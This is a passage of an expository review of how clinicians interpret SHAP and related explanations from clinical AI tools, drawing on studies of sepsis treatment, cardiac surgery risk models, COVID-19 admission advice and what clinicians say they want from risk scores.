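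Expertise may also protect clinicians from persuasive explanations. The skin-lesion experiment of August 2026 compared members of the public with primary care physicians. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), wrong advice reduced the public's accuracy by 14.6% on its own and by 21.1% with an explanation from a language model. The physicians were much more resistant to explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Compared with a plain prediction, explanations did not significantly change the physicians' accuracy, but their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. Accuracy scores do not capture the benefit of this, which is that a physician who knows when to be unsure can order another test or ask a colleague.

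A SHAP display could help most if a strange attribution made a clinician reject a wrong prediction. Clinicians seem to react to such attributions, but there is little evidence that this improves their decisions. In interviews after the prescription experiment, one participant objected to a local explanation dominated by tumour size: "I feel this could be biased in some way." The participant had inferred that most of the AI's decisions would depend on tumour size. Naiseh classes this as a misreading, because a local explanation describes one recommendation, not the system's general behaviour.

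The participant's suspicion could still have been useful if tumour size was a poor reason to confirm or reject that prescription. But it is unclear from the interview whether the recommendation was wrong or whether the participant rejected it. Clinicians who reject advice because its explanation looks odd can also reject correct advice, as the Australian deterioration data showed.

Researchers could measure this trade-off by pairing both right and wrong advice with plausible attributions, odd attributions or none. The experiments on antidepressants, prescriptions and sepsis doses did not vary the attributions in this way. Nagendran and colleagues deliberately kept the explanations identical in the sepsis simulation, because varying their quality as well would have required many more groups of physicians.

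## How clinicians read attributions while working through a case

A physician who rejects a model's advice after being shown a SHAP chart may have used the chart to spot an error, been confused by it or not read it. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases if they record only the final answer. Some therefore use the think-aloud method, in which they watch clinicians use a working prototype and ask them to say what they are thinking.

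Bergomi and colleagues had two of the ten specialists in their COVID-19 experiment talk as they worked through cases. A researcher sat with each specialist and spoke only if the specialist went silent for about ten seconds. Both specialists spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on an explanation made of if-then rules. One of them also studied the patients' data for longer when the models were wrong. Both still agreed with nine of the ten predictions, although five of the ten were incorrect.

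Think-aloud sessions can show that a misreading happens and how it arises, but not how common it is, because they involve a handful of volunteers and a few selected cases. Speaking aloud may also make clinicians more careful than they would be on a busy ward, and they can describe only the influences they notice.

Researchers also have to distinguish a clinician who misreads the chart from one who reads it correctly and disagrees. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer models, clinicians watched a training video and answered ten questions before they judged which of two predictions was better. One question was about which features in a sample SHAP plot raised the predicted chance of survival. The precaution is sensible because seven of the 15 heart professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* were unsure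 what some part of the SHAP chart meant, although most called it intuitive after a short explanation.

### Talking through sepsis treatment

The most detailed study of this kind is *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, in which 24 American intensive-care clinicians made treatment decisions for patients with sepsis. Fifteen were senior physicians, three physicians in specialist training, and six advanced practice providers, a group that includes nurse practitioners. In a video call, each clinician reviewed the records of four real patients and decided whether to raise, lower or maintain the doses of fluid and vasopressor. The treatment advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, the dosing model described earlier.

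The screen showed more with each new patient:

1. For the first patient, there was no AI advice.
2. For the second, there was a recommendation in words.
3. For the third, there was a recommendation and a SHAP chart of five features.
4. For the fourth, there was a recommendation and a chart ranking five possible treatments by their estimated value. Colours showed how often clinicians had chosen each treatment for similar patients.

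The patients came in random order, but every clinician saw the displays in the same order, so they had more practice by the time they saw the explanations. The researchers also chose moments when the AI's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients. This gave participants a reason to question the advice, but it means the rates of agreement are a poor guide to how clinicians would respond to more ordinary advice.

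The SHAP chart, like the feature list in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, explained only why the model had placed the patient in a certain group, not why it recommended a treatment for that group. The SHAP values came from a separate boosted-tree model that the researchers had trained to predict a patient's group.

On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with words alone (p = 0.018), and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher (p < 0.001). But their confidence in the treatment they had just chosen did not differ significantly across the four displays (p = 0.11), so there is no clear evidence that the explained advice made them more confident. They also rated the cases 1.08 points more difficult with the ranked treatments than with no AI (p = 0.003).

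The displays made little difference to what clinicians chose. Clinicians matched the AI on both fluid and vasopressor in about 42% of decisions with each of the three AI displays, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. With only 24 decisions per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The transcripts helped to explain why the average changed so little. The researchers sorted the clinicians into four patterns:

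| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision from their own assessment |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of the advice and rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either adopted a recommendation whole or overrode it |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

One physician who negotiated did not object to the small vasopressor dose the AI recommended, but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug only if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. Another was willing to let the AI set the amount of fluid once they agreed that the patient needed some. Simply counting agreements would record the first physician as rejecting the vasopressor, even though the patient might still receive it later.

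Clinicians who considered the advice tended to defer to it when they were unsure. One was ambivalent about a patient with slightly low blood pressure and a falling heart rate, and decided to do what the AI recommended. The same clinician rejected outright the vasopressor dose it recommended for another patient. Some clinicians who ignored the advice were still influenced by it. One physician said that a recommendation had made them think about vasopressors more than usual, but they gave only fluid, as originally planned.

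These patterns did not follow seniority. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a scoping review, describes studies in which staff worried that novices would follow recommendations automatically. But in the sepsis study, both clinicians who relied on the AI were senior physicians, and two of the seven who ignored it were not. The numbers are too small to show that seniority makes no difference.

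The SHAP chart helped clinicians decide how seriously to take a recommendation as a whole, but not which part of it to accept. The ranked treatments were better suited to that second decision. One physician had planned to restart a vasopressor but switched to fluid after seeing that few clinicians had restarted the drug in similar patients. Colleagues' behaviour was part of what persuaded this physician, and other participants worried that showing this behaviour in a chart would teach novices their colleagues' common mistakes.

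### Signs of confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. An explanation could strengthen it by listing features from which a clinician can pick those that support their view. The main evidence for this in a tabular model comes from *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, which tested CORONET, a tool that advises whether to admit a patient who has both cancer and COVID-19.

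CORONET gives a score from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge below 1. Its explanation has a SHAP bar chart and a plot that places the patient among earlier patients, with colours showing the earlier patients' outcomes. The 23 participants, mostly doctors, saw still images of this output in an online questionnaire. Nobody watched them or heard their reasoning, and nine finished in less than 15 minutes, so the study provides less evidence of how they thought than a think-aloud session would.

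The evidence comes from the decision times mentioned earlier. With explanations, participants took more than twice as long to go against the tool as to follow it (p < 0.001). With the score alone, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.097). The researchers suggest that an explanation reassured participants who already agreed with the tool and made the others stop to think.

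However, participants gave only a final answer. A doctor who first wanted to admit a patient but changed their mind after reading the bars would count as agreeing with the tool, so the response times can't show whether the explanations confirmed doctors' judgments or changed them. If the explanations did make people think longer before overruling the tool, that extra thought could be a benefit.

The participants' ratings do not fit confirmation bias very well. When the tool agreed with their first decision, 22% felt more reassured with explanations than without, and 35% felt less reassured. Some may have found that the tool had reached their conclusion for reasons they did not share. Explanations also did little to help participants anticipate errors. When asked whether they understood when and why the tool might be wrong, 57% gave the same rating with explanations as without, and 17% gave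 a lower one.

### Single values, trends and syndromes

Clinicians often care less about a measurement than about how it is changing. A lactate of 4.0 is worrying if it was 1.5 two hours ago and encouraging if it was 8.0. "For several parameters, the trajectory matters more than a single value," one cardiologist said in the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. Another said that an 83% risk of worsening heart failure meant little to them, but that a tenfold rise in the risk would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

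A SHAP chart can show how much a trend contributed to a prediction only if the model has an input for that trend. Developers can add one by calculating the slope of the readings, but clinicians don't normally use a quantity like "pulse (trend)". In *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried to solve this problem with six clinicians at a children's hospital in China. Their models predict complications after heart surgery, using records of 1,826 operations, a quarter of which led to complications. Each series of readings is converted into several inputs, including its mean, spread and slope.

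Like Prescience, VBridge gives all the inputs from one series a single bar, which a clinician can open to see the parts. It compares each value with a normal range, calculated from similar patients who had no complications. A line connects the feature to a graph of the original readings. VBridge can also highlight the stretch of the graph that affected the feature most. It finds this by replacing one short stretch at a time with a straight line and recalculating the feature to see which replacement changes it most.

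One physician used VBridge to study a two-month-old whom the models had flagged for several complications. Low oxygen saturation and high lactate had two of the longer bars, mainly because of their mean values. The physician opened the graphs to find out when and why lactate had started to rise, which a mean cannot show. Oxygen saturation had been low for almost the whole operation. Lactate was normal at first, began to rise after 2 pm and exceeded the normal range after 3 pm.

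The physician first thought that the heart-lung bypass had caused the rise in lactate. But the pulse graph suggested that the bypass began at about 3 pm, and lactate was already high at 3:11, too soon for the bypass to explain it. A sudden drop in pulse at about 2:30 looked like an emergency during the operation, which the physician judged the more likely cause. The physician also suspected that the low oxygen and high lactate were both caused by a heart defect that sends oxygen-poor blood around the body. The physician had combined measurements that SHAP showed as separate bars into a syndrome and a sequence of events.

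The physician then turned on the highlighting to see whether the model had "captured" the drop at 2:30, but most of the highlighted stretches fell in the bypass period. This slightly surprised the physician, who still judged the prediction trustworthy. The highlighting could not show whether the model had captured the drop, because it marks the readings that most changed a feature such as the mean pulse, not those that most changed the prediction.

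### Features that clinicians mistake for reasons

Clinicians expect a reason for a treatment to make physiological sense. During the sepsis sessions, one SHAP chart listed a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that tends to rise with dehydration. One clinician could not work out why a low level would be a reason to start fluid rather than a vasopressor, and went against the AI's advice. Another had assumed that the advice depended on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and found it tiring to work out why urea was on the chart instead.

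The first clinician's objection was medically sound, but the model had not made the inference the clinician objected to. The model used urea to help assign the patient to a group, then based its recommendation on the past results of treatments in that group. The designers had put the chart beside the recommendation, which invited clinicians to read the chart as the reason for the recommendation. A clinician can therefore reject advice because of a flaw in the explanation rather than in the advice.

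Treatments used as predictors cause a different kind of confusion. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts deterioration on the ward. The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that, like SHAP, measures contributions against a baseline. In their example, one of the strongest contributors was the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving. Like the antibiotic orders in Epic's first sepsis model, this setting partly reflects the staff's worry about the patient. A test order can predict deterioration for the same reason.

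The survey also included explanations that list changes which would lower the predicted risk. For the example patient, these were a slower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less delivered oxygen. The first three describe a healthier patient, but a nurse who took the fourth as advice could harm the patient. The researchers did not see anyone make this mistake, though the display leaves room for it. Brown and colleagues also asked participants to rank the most important signs of risk before and after each explanation, and attributions influenced their thinking more than the other two types of explanation did.

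One cardiologist came closer to treating a correlation as a cause. After seeing a SHAP chart of heart-failure risk in the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, the cardiologist said it would inform medication doses and prompt a search for anaemia or iron deficiency. A low haemoglobin is worth investigating regardless of the model's output, but using the chart to change a dose requires a causal assumption. The model was trained on 173 sets of laboratory results, and the researchers had confirmed which patients were deteriorating partly by checking who had received furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. Those data do not show how a patient would respond to a different dose.

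Some features, such as age, don't point to a treatment because nobody can change them. For one infant in the VBridge study, the two features with the longest bars were the length of the operation and the time on bypass, and the operation was already over. The physician had suspected that both mattered and welcomed the "confirmation from the model". The physician then used VBridge to replace each value with a normal one, but neither change noticeably affected the prediction. Although the length of the operation could no longer be changed, it was still one reason to watch the infant more closely.

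A clinician can also read a chart correctly and not know what to do with it. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, nurses and physicians tried a chart of the features behind advice on ventilator settings, as part of group discussions of its design. Both groups correctly identified what the chart showed and which feature had an importance of 80%. But the physicians questioned how anyone would interpret or act on it in practice, and the nurses doubted that nursing staff would use it. None of the clinicians who thought aloud in these studies was a ward nurse or a member of a discharge team, so it is unclear how attributions fit into a nurse's decision to call for help or a team's plan to prevent readmission.

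### What the model cannot see

A physician at the bedside has information that the model doesn't. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the sepsis study said they would want to examine the patient before choosing a treatment. Some would raise the patient's legs, which sends extra blood to the heart and quickly tests whether fluid would help. Others would use ultrasound. One said that disagreeing with the AI about the amount of fluid would be a reason to go into the room and do both. Three mentioned the patient's general appearance, or as one put it, "How ill do they look?" One of the two specialists who thought aloud for Bergomi and colleagues also saw the lack of face-to-face contact as a limitation.

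In the COVID-19 admission study, many participants agreed with CORONET's recommendations even though the tool lacked decisive information. CORONET predicts only how severe a patient's COVID-19 is likely to be, and the researchers included two patients who needed admission because of complications of cancer treatment. Three days after chemotherapy, the first patient, "Daniel", had failing kidneys and tumour lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells release their contents into the blood. CORONET recommended discharge, and 15 of the 23 participants agreed. The second, "Christine", had also had recent chemotherapy. This time the recommendation to discharge came with an explanation, and 11 participants agreed.

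Fewer people followed the wrong advice when it came with an explanation, but the explanation may not be the reason, because the two patients were different and participants always saw Christine's case later. The explanation also could not have shown the problem directly, because CORONET does not take the complications of chemotherapy into account. Participants had to notice from the case description that the tool left out something they needed to consider. One later commented that it should take into account whether patients were having chemotherapy.

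Missing information is a good reason to overrule a model when the clinician can name the missing fact and say how it changes the patient's risk, as with Daniel's kidneys. A general belief that computers cannot see patients is a weaker reason, because it would justify overruling any prediction, including correct ones. In the sepsis study, some clinicians argued that human judgement was better because the AI lacked bedside data, although they could not examine the patients either and had roughly the same data as the model.

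### When the model may have found something

A model's attributions can differ from clinical reasoning without being wrong. If a model used only the signs a clinician already weighs, and weighed them in the same way, the clinician would learn little from it. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of a SHAP-based system in which developers cared most about interpretability and clinicians cared most about clinical plausibility. But a clinician who accepts only plausible attributions will reject real discoveries along with the errors.

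A possible example comes from the sepsis sessions, where eight clinicians expected the AI to follow treatment guidelines, which call for fluid first and then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. When it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure seemed adequate, one physician said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." The researchers point out that some evidence favours giving vasopressors early, so the advice could have been right despite departing from the guidelines. It remained unproven, because the model's estimates come from records of past treatment rather than a trial.

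The second VBridge case is the best example of a useful surprise. Before looking at the model's explanation, a physician with about 20 years' experience reviewed the record of an 11-month-old who had had heart surgery. Oxygen, pulse and lactate looked normal, and the physician expected no complications. But the model predicted a high risk of lung complications. Two of the largest contributions to that prediction came from carboxyhaemoglobin, which doctors measure to detect carbon monoxide poisoning, and red cell distribution width, a measure of how much red blood cells vary in size. Both were above the normal range.

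The physician could explain the second finding. Variable red cells can be a sign of iron-deficiency anaemia, which might leave the infant more vulnerable to infection, and heart surgeons tend not to pay much attention to this test. The first finding was a complete surprise. The carboxyhaemoglobin level was highest just after the infant had been breathing out unusually little carbon dioxide, and the physician wanted to study the link with colleagues. Meanwhile, the physician accepted that the infant was at risk and decided to watch more closely.

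Cheng and colleagues do not report whether the infant developed a complication, so it is unclear whether the expert learned from the model or abandoned a correct judgement because of it. Both physicians in the case studies had helped to design VBridge, so they knew the system well and may have wanted it to succeed.

A clinician can still make some checks to separate a real pattern from an artefact, starting with whether the value itself is genuine. While developing VBridge, the researchers traced readings that looked like a cardiac arrest to a faulty sensor. A single odd reading is easier to recognize as an error on a graph than in an average.

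If the value is genuine, the clinician can compare it with those of similar patients, since a large contribution needs more explanation when the value is ordinary than when it is extreme. The clinician can then replace the value with a normal one to test how much the prediction depends on it. For the two-month-old, this test confirmed the importance of low oxygen and high lactate but did not confirm that of the long operation. Like interventional SHAP, the test can produce combinations of values that no real patient could have, and it shows only how the model behaves.

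The timing of events offers some evidence about the patient rather than the model. The first VBridge physician abandoned the bypass theory because lactate had risen too early, and a clinician can rule out an attribution's apparent meaning in the same way, though confirming it is harder. To find out whether carboxyhaemoglobin really predicts lung complications, which no display can settle for a single infant, researchers would need to check whether the link holds in other patients and other hospitals, and after accounting for the treatments that the patients received.

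A clinician who has to decide before anyone does this research can consider how much harm a wrong decision would do. Both VBridge physicians responded with closer observation, which does little harm if the pattern turns out to be an artefact. Starting a drug because of the same unexplained attribution would be much harder to justify.

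## What clinicians say they want instead

The VBridge physicians used graphs, normal ranges and the order of events to work out what an attribution meant. Other researchers have asked clinicians directly what a risk score should come with, using interviews, surveys and co-design, in which future users help to design a tool. These methods are useful for finding out why a tool fits badly into clinical work, but they provide weaker evidence of what would improve decisions, because people can be mistaken about what would help them.

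For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto about an imaginary tool. All ten already knew something about machine learning. The six from intensive care imagined an alarm for a cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the four from the emergency department imagined a high urgency score for a patient who looked well. The interviewers also asked whether particular kinds of explanation, such as examples of similar patients, would be helpful. The clinicians' refusals are more informative than their approvals, because extra information is no burden in an imaginary emergency and so is easy to approve.

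In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) held focus groups with 21 nurses and physicians from a children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh. The groups reviewed five displays of real SHAP values from a tree model that estimated a child's risk of dying in hospital.

*Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) describes work with a neurological intensive care unit in Zurich on a tool that predicts delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to part of the brain that can follow a bleed around it. The researchers surveyed 95 physicians and nurses before a prototype existed. Later, seven clinicians thought aloud while looking at a prototype that showed Shapley values.

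In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) also worked with primary-care clinicians on designs for a tool that helps choose antidepressants. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used Epic's sepsis model at work, then built a different sepsis tool and showed it to the same six people.

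### Reasons that make clinical sense

Clinicians still want to know which features drove a prediction. Those in Toronto said this would let them compare the model's output with their own judgement and justify a decision to patients and colleagues. More than 87% of participants in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, the study of admission advice for cancer patients with COVID-19, called feature contributions important. The Pittsburgh groups used the SHAP displays to judge whether a prediction was believable.

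Bienefeld and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they report that clinicians found Shapley values unhelpful. But their prototype showed Shapley values both in a bar chart of facts known at admission, such as established grades for the severity of the bleed, and in a heatmap of how much each laboratory measurement contributed over time. One senior physician said that the contributors to the baseline risk in the bar chart made sense, but said of the heatmap, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." The heatmap was more complicated and also contained less familiar predictors, so it's unclear from the interview which of these was the problem.

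The developers hoped the model would find unknown patterns, but the clinicians trusted it more when it relied on relationships already established by medical studies. One doctor saw that a high white-cell count raised the predicted risk and wondered whether this was a random correlation. Another was reluctant to trust creatinine, a measure of kidney function, as a predictor, but saw that it would be a valuable new marker if the model was right.

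The doctors had good reason to be suspicious, because the developers had started with 60 factors and records of only 143 patients, so some factors could easily have looked predictive by chance. The developers were confident that the model had chosen the most relevant factors, but they needed data from other patients to support this. Only four developers took part, so the study provides little evidence about developers in general.

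Clinicians do not want an explanation with every prediction. Jacobs and colleagues recommend explanations on demand that address conflicts between the model's prediction and the usual standard of care. *User Centered Design*, a set of slides from the Canadian mathematics research centre BIRS, discusses the study and adds that clinicians should not have to decide whether to trust a tool at each decision point. An emergency physician in Toronto said that an unexplained conflict between the model and the clinical protocol would make doctors nervous.

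*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies, found that people considered explanations most important when the AI and the clinician disagreed. Some clinicians saw less need for them, since doctors cannot always explain their own diagnoses either.

Showing explanations only on demand would save time but would help little when the clinician and the model make the same mistake. In the COVID-19 admission study, most participants agreed with the wrong advice to discharge "Daniel", the patient with failing kidneys. Those who saw no conflict between this advice and their own judgment would have had no reason to open an explanation.

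### Baselines and trends

The Pittsburgh clinicians wanted the risk as a percentage with the baseline beside it. They found a predicted risk of 40% more worrying if they knew the baseline was 2%. SHAP already calculates a baseline, so a designer can meet this request by displaying it prominently and saying which patients it describes.

Several nurses also wanted to see how the risk had changed. A child whose risk has been high for days may need less urgent attention than one whose risk is lower but has just risen. SHAP values can help to explain such a change if the model and the baseline stay the same. Suppose a patient's sepsis risk rises from 20% to 36% in four hours:

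| | Earlier | Now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Lactate | +4 points | +15 points | +11 points |
| Respiratory rate | +6 points | +11 points | +5 points |
| **Predicted risk** | **20%** | **36%** | **+16 points** |

The changes in the attributions must add up to the change in the prediction. The last column would show a nurse what had changed since the previous check, whereas the usual chart compares the patient with an average patient.

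Clinicians also want to see trends in the measurements themselves. One SHAP bar in Pittsburgh was labeled "Cr change from min > 0.35", meaning creatinine had risen by more than 0.35 from its lowest value. Participants wanted to see the lowest value, the current value and the exact increase. They also asked to see treatments, because a low score on a test of consciousness is less worrying in a child under sedation. Barda and colleagues added simpler wording and graphs of the original readings to their final display. They left out treatments because they assumed clinicians could find them elsewhere in the health record, and they left out risk trends because they had set out to explain single predictions.

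Zhang and colleagues built SepsisLab, a prototype that plots a patient's past sepsis risk and projects it up to four hours ahead. An emergency physician had told them that Epic's alerts for emergency patients usually came three to four hours after staff had recognized sepsis. All six clinicians liked the projection.

Clinicians at different hospitals said they wanted trends after using or seeing real tools, so the evidence for this preference is fairly good. However, a projection is harder to interpret than a record of past risk, because a model trained on treated patients predicts what usually happens under treatment. A flat projected line does not mean that the patient would be safe without treatment.

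### Uncertainty and unfamiliar patients

Clinicians in Toronto wanted to know how certain each prediction was. Some suggested that the software should report only very certain predictions, which would reduce the number of alarms. This would also remove advice about ambiguous patients, for whom clinicians may need it most.

In the COVID-19 admission study, more participants answered "strongly agree" about knowing the model's uncertainty than about any other kind of information. But these answers did not differ significantly from those about feature contributions, so it is unclear whether participants valued knowing the uncertainty more. They considered the mathematical principles behind the model significantly less important.

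A predicted risk of 50% can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. The model may have learned from thousands of similar patients, half of whom became ill, or the patient's most informative tests may be missing. A clinician might accept the estimate as the best available in the first case and order a test in the second.

SepsisLab uses two measures of uncertainty. One is entropy:

$$e = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

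Here *p* is the predicted probability of sepsis. Entropy is highest when *p* is 50% and falls towards zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. Entropy depends only on *p*, so it gives the clinician no information beyond the risk score. Both patients in the example above would have the same entropy.

The other measure distinguishes between them. The software fills in the missing test results with many plausible combinations of values, calculates a risk for each and measures how widely the risks vary. The range on the graph is wide if the missing results could change the prediction a lot.

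The range can be narrow even when the model does not suit the patient. The software draws the plausible values from a distribution it estimated from earlier patients. If the new patient has a condition that hardly any of them had, the model could be wrong for every combination of values and still produce a narrow range. To warn about such a patient, software would need to measure how much the patient differs from those in the training data.

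The Toronto clinicians asked for a simpler solution to part of this problem. They wanted to know what the model had left out, such as a relevant part of the patient's history, and would accept imperfect accuracy if they understood the reason for it. The tool in the COVID-19 study could have displayed a fixed notice that it did not consider complications of chemotherapy. That would probably have been more useful for Daniel than a precise range around the wrong risk. However, the evidence for this request comes from imaginary tools, and clinicians might soon stop reading a permanent notice.

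### Evidence from patients and published studies

Clinicians want evidence that a model works. All the clinicians in the Pittsburgh study cared how accurate the model was and whether it agreed with medical knowledge. Those who knew more about modelling also wanted to know how the researchers had built the model and how it compared with existing scores for the risk of death in children's intensive care.

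An accuracy figure can mislead without these details. The Pittsburgh model had a high AUC of 0.94 on patients from a later year. The researchers used data up to 24 hours before death for children who died, and up to discharge, when most children have recovered, for the others. So the test compared dying children with children who were about to go home. A physician on a morning round has the harder task of finding the child who will deteriorate among many who are still seriously ill.

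Published accuracy may persuade clinicians to try a tool, but clinicians in Toronto said they would keep using it only if it was repeatedly right about their own patients. Personal experience can be a poor test, however. If a doctor responds to an alarm and prevents a cardiac arrest, the alarm looks the same as a false one because no arrest follows. A doctor also sees too few cardiac arrests to judge a model reliably from memory.

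Examples of similar patients were less popular than developers might expect. The Toronto clinicians thought such examples could help with a difficult diagnosis but did not find them appealing in an emergency. They also pointed out that patients with the same outcome may have reached it in very different ways. Some mainly wanted to know what doctors had done for the similar patients and how those patients had fared, but a few matched records are not a reliable guide to treatment.

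For *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023), a team led by Qian Yang at Cornell University looked at how clinicians check one another's suggestions, which they often do by citing scientific papers. The team then used GPT-3, an early large language model, in a prototype that also cites papers. Its screen shows the patient's history and test results, the AI's suggested diagnosis and treatment, and relevant studies with a short summary of each, according to *When do doctors trust the AI's recommendation* (2023). Doctors preferred this evidence to an explanation of how the AI worked. Many also wanted to know whether the tool itself had been validated in clinical trials, according to Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors' trust by giving advice like a colleague*.

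These requests are for different kinds of evidence. A trial of an antidepressant can support the choice of that drug, but researchers would have to test the model itself to find out whether it usually chooses well. Published trials are also less useful for a risk score, since no trial can confirm that a particular patient has a 36% risk of sepsis.

To be useful, a study must also match the patient and the decision. *Clinical Evidence Engine* (2021), an earlier proof of concept for literature-based support, mentions PICO, which frames a medical question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome. If a clinician is considering venlafaxine for a patient with depression and heart disease, a venlafaxine trial that excluded people with heart disease doesn't match the population. A summary that omits the exclusion could make bad advice look well supported.

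A literature search can help a clinician reject wrong advice only if it also returns studies that count against the advice. The earlier experiment with language-model answers is a reason for caution, because physicians switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often when the wrong ones came with a citation.

### What to do next

Clinicians most consistently ask for help with the next step. Primary-care clinicians wanted an antidepressant tool to show what to do next and to involve the patient in the decision. Several participants in Pittsburgh wanted to know how to reduce a child's risk. Of the six clinicians who had used Epic's sepsis model, five said they ignored the score because they did not know what it was for or what to do about it. One of the six said a score of 10% or 90% might not change the decision, but a simple reminder to consider sepsis could help.

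A risk model cannot meet this request just by highlighting the features that a doctor can change. Bienefeld and colleagues considered letting clinicians alter a value and see the new score, but worried that a clinician who lowered the creatinine value on the screen might conclude that treating the kidneys would protect the brain. The model had learned only which measurements were associated with later ischaemia, so a lower score would not mean a lower risk for the patient. One of their physicians wanted to know whether the risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, a drug that reduces pressure in the skull. Answering that would require a model of the drug's effect.

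Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by suggesting tests instead of treatments. SepsisLab lists up to five missing laboratory tests in a bar chart. The chart looks like a feature attribution, but its bars show how much each test would be expected to reduce the uncertainty of the prediction. The expected reduction for test *i* is

$$U - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} U_{i,k}$$

*U* is the current uncertainty, measured by how widely the predicted risks vary. The software draws *K* = 500 plausible results for the test, calculates the uncertainty that would remain after each one, *U*<sub>i,k</sub>, and averages these figures. Suppose the uncertainty is now 12 percentage points and would fall to an average of 5 points with a lactate result and 10 points with a white-cell count. The bar for lactate would then be 7 points long and the bar for the white-cell count 2 points. The clinician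 can select either test, or both, and see how the projected range would narrow.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on past intensive-care records. With no laboratory results, the model had an AUC of 0.79. Adding the 9.6% of results that the software selected as most useful raised the AUC to 0.89, compared with 0.90 when every result was included. The software therefore chose informative tests, at least for prediction. But past records contain results only for tests that doctors chose to order, so they are an imperfect guide to what would happen if the software prompted new tests.

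A test can narrow the prediction without changing the treatment. If a doctor would give antibiotics at any risk above 30%, a lactate result that narrows the range from 50–90% to 65–75% does not change the decision. A different test might identify the source of the infection and change the choice of drug, yet have a shorter bar in the explanation because it hardly affects the risk score.

The six clinicians liked the test suggestions and said they would use them. One physician responded to the model's suggestions with "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs." The physician meant this as praise, but it could also be a sign of overreliance, which matters because each extra test takes time, costs money and may require more blood from the patient. The evaluation consisted of the clinicians' comments in sessions of about 30 minutes. They knew the tool was a response to their own complaints,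 which may have made them more generous.

There is more direct evidence for recommending an action in emergencies. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports that clinicians can make better decisions about life-saving interventions when an AI supplies information and recommends an action, even if it sometimes recommends the wrong one. The researchers also warn that recommendations may harm teamwork and clinicians' sense of control, and are hard to time well while a patient's condition is changing. Participants in Zhang's interviews had a related objection to Epic's model. They saw it as a competitor because it went straight to the final judgement instead of helping them form and test hypotheses.

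### Nurses and physicians

Nurses and physicians may need different displays because they use warnings differently. In Pittsburgh, physicians wanted help assessing patients and deciding which ones to see first. They preferred interactive charts that let them explore the data. Nurses wanted to know about important changes and what would justify intervening or calling a physician. They tended to prefer a simpler, fixed display that grouped features by type of assessment, such as laboratory tests and vital signs.

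These differences are plausible, but the study cannot show how general they are. The researchers scheduled the focus groups around availability, and the nurses all attended the same session, so a few persuasive speakers could have shaped the whole group's preferences.

In Zurich, nurses and physicians were about equally willing to use the proposed tool (the correlation between professional role and intention to use it was r = 0.02), although physicians expected it to be somewhat easier to use (r = 0.27). The two groups may still disagree about the tool's design, which the survey was less suited to detect.

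Poor warnings may also affect nurses more than physicians. A user of Epic's sepsis model said nurses had to acknowledge each alert, for example by recording that treatment had started or that they had told a physician. They could silence an alert briefly, but it would return. An explanation that takes 30 seconds to read might be acceptable to a physician who opens it once, but a burden for a nurse who receives the same alert several times in a shift.

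### Putting SHAP values into words

A language model could turn a SHAP chart into a sentence for clinicians who find the bars hard to read. Some experimental tools for clinicians already include language models. For example, Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues (2024) combined one with clinical decision support in *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support*.

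For the invented sepsis patient, an accurate sentence would be "Compared with the average patient, this patient's lactate raised the predicted risk by 15 percentage points and respiratory rate raised it by 11." A language model might instead write that poor blood flow has raised the lactate and that the patient needs fluid. That sounds more like a colleague, but the diagnosis and the treatment recommendation don't come from the SHAP values, and either could be wrong even if the risk score is right.

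Developers can automatically check whether the features, directions and numbers in the text match the original attributions, but a clinician needs to review claims about causes and treatments. Even an accurate rewording would have all the weaknesses of the attributions, including their dependence on the baseline and on how SHAP handles correlated inputs. It might also make those weaknesses harder to notice than a chart would, because fluent prose does not look like the output of a calculation.

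### From preferences to better decisions

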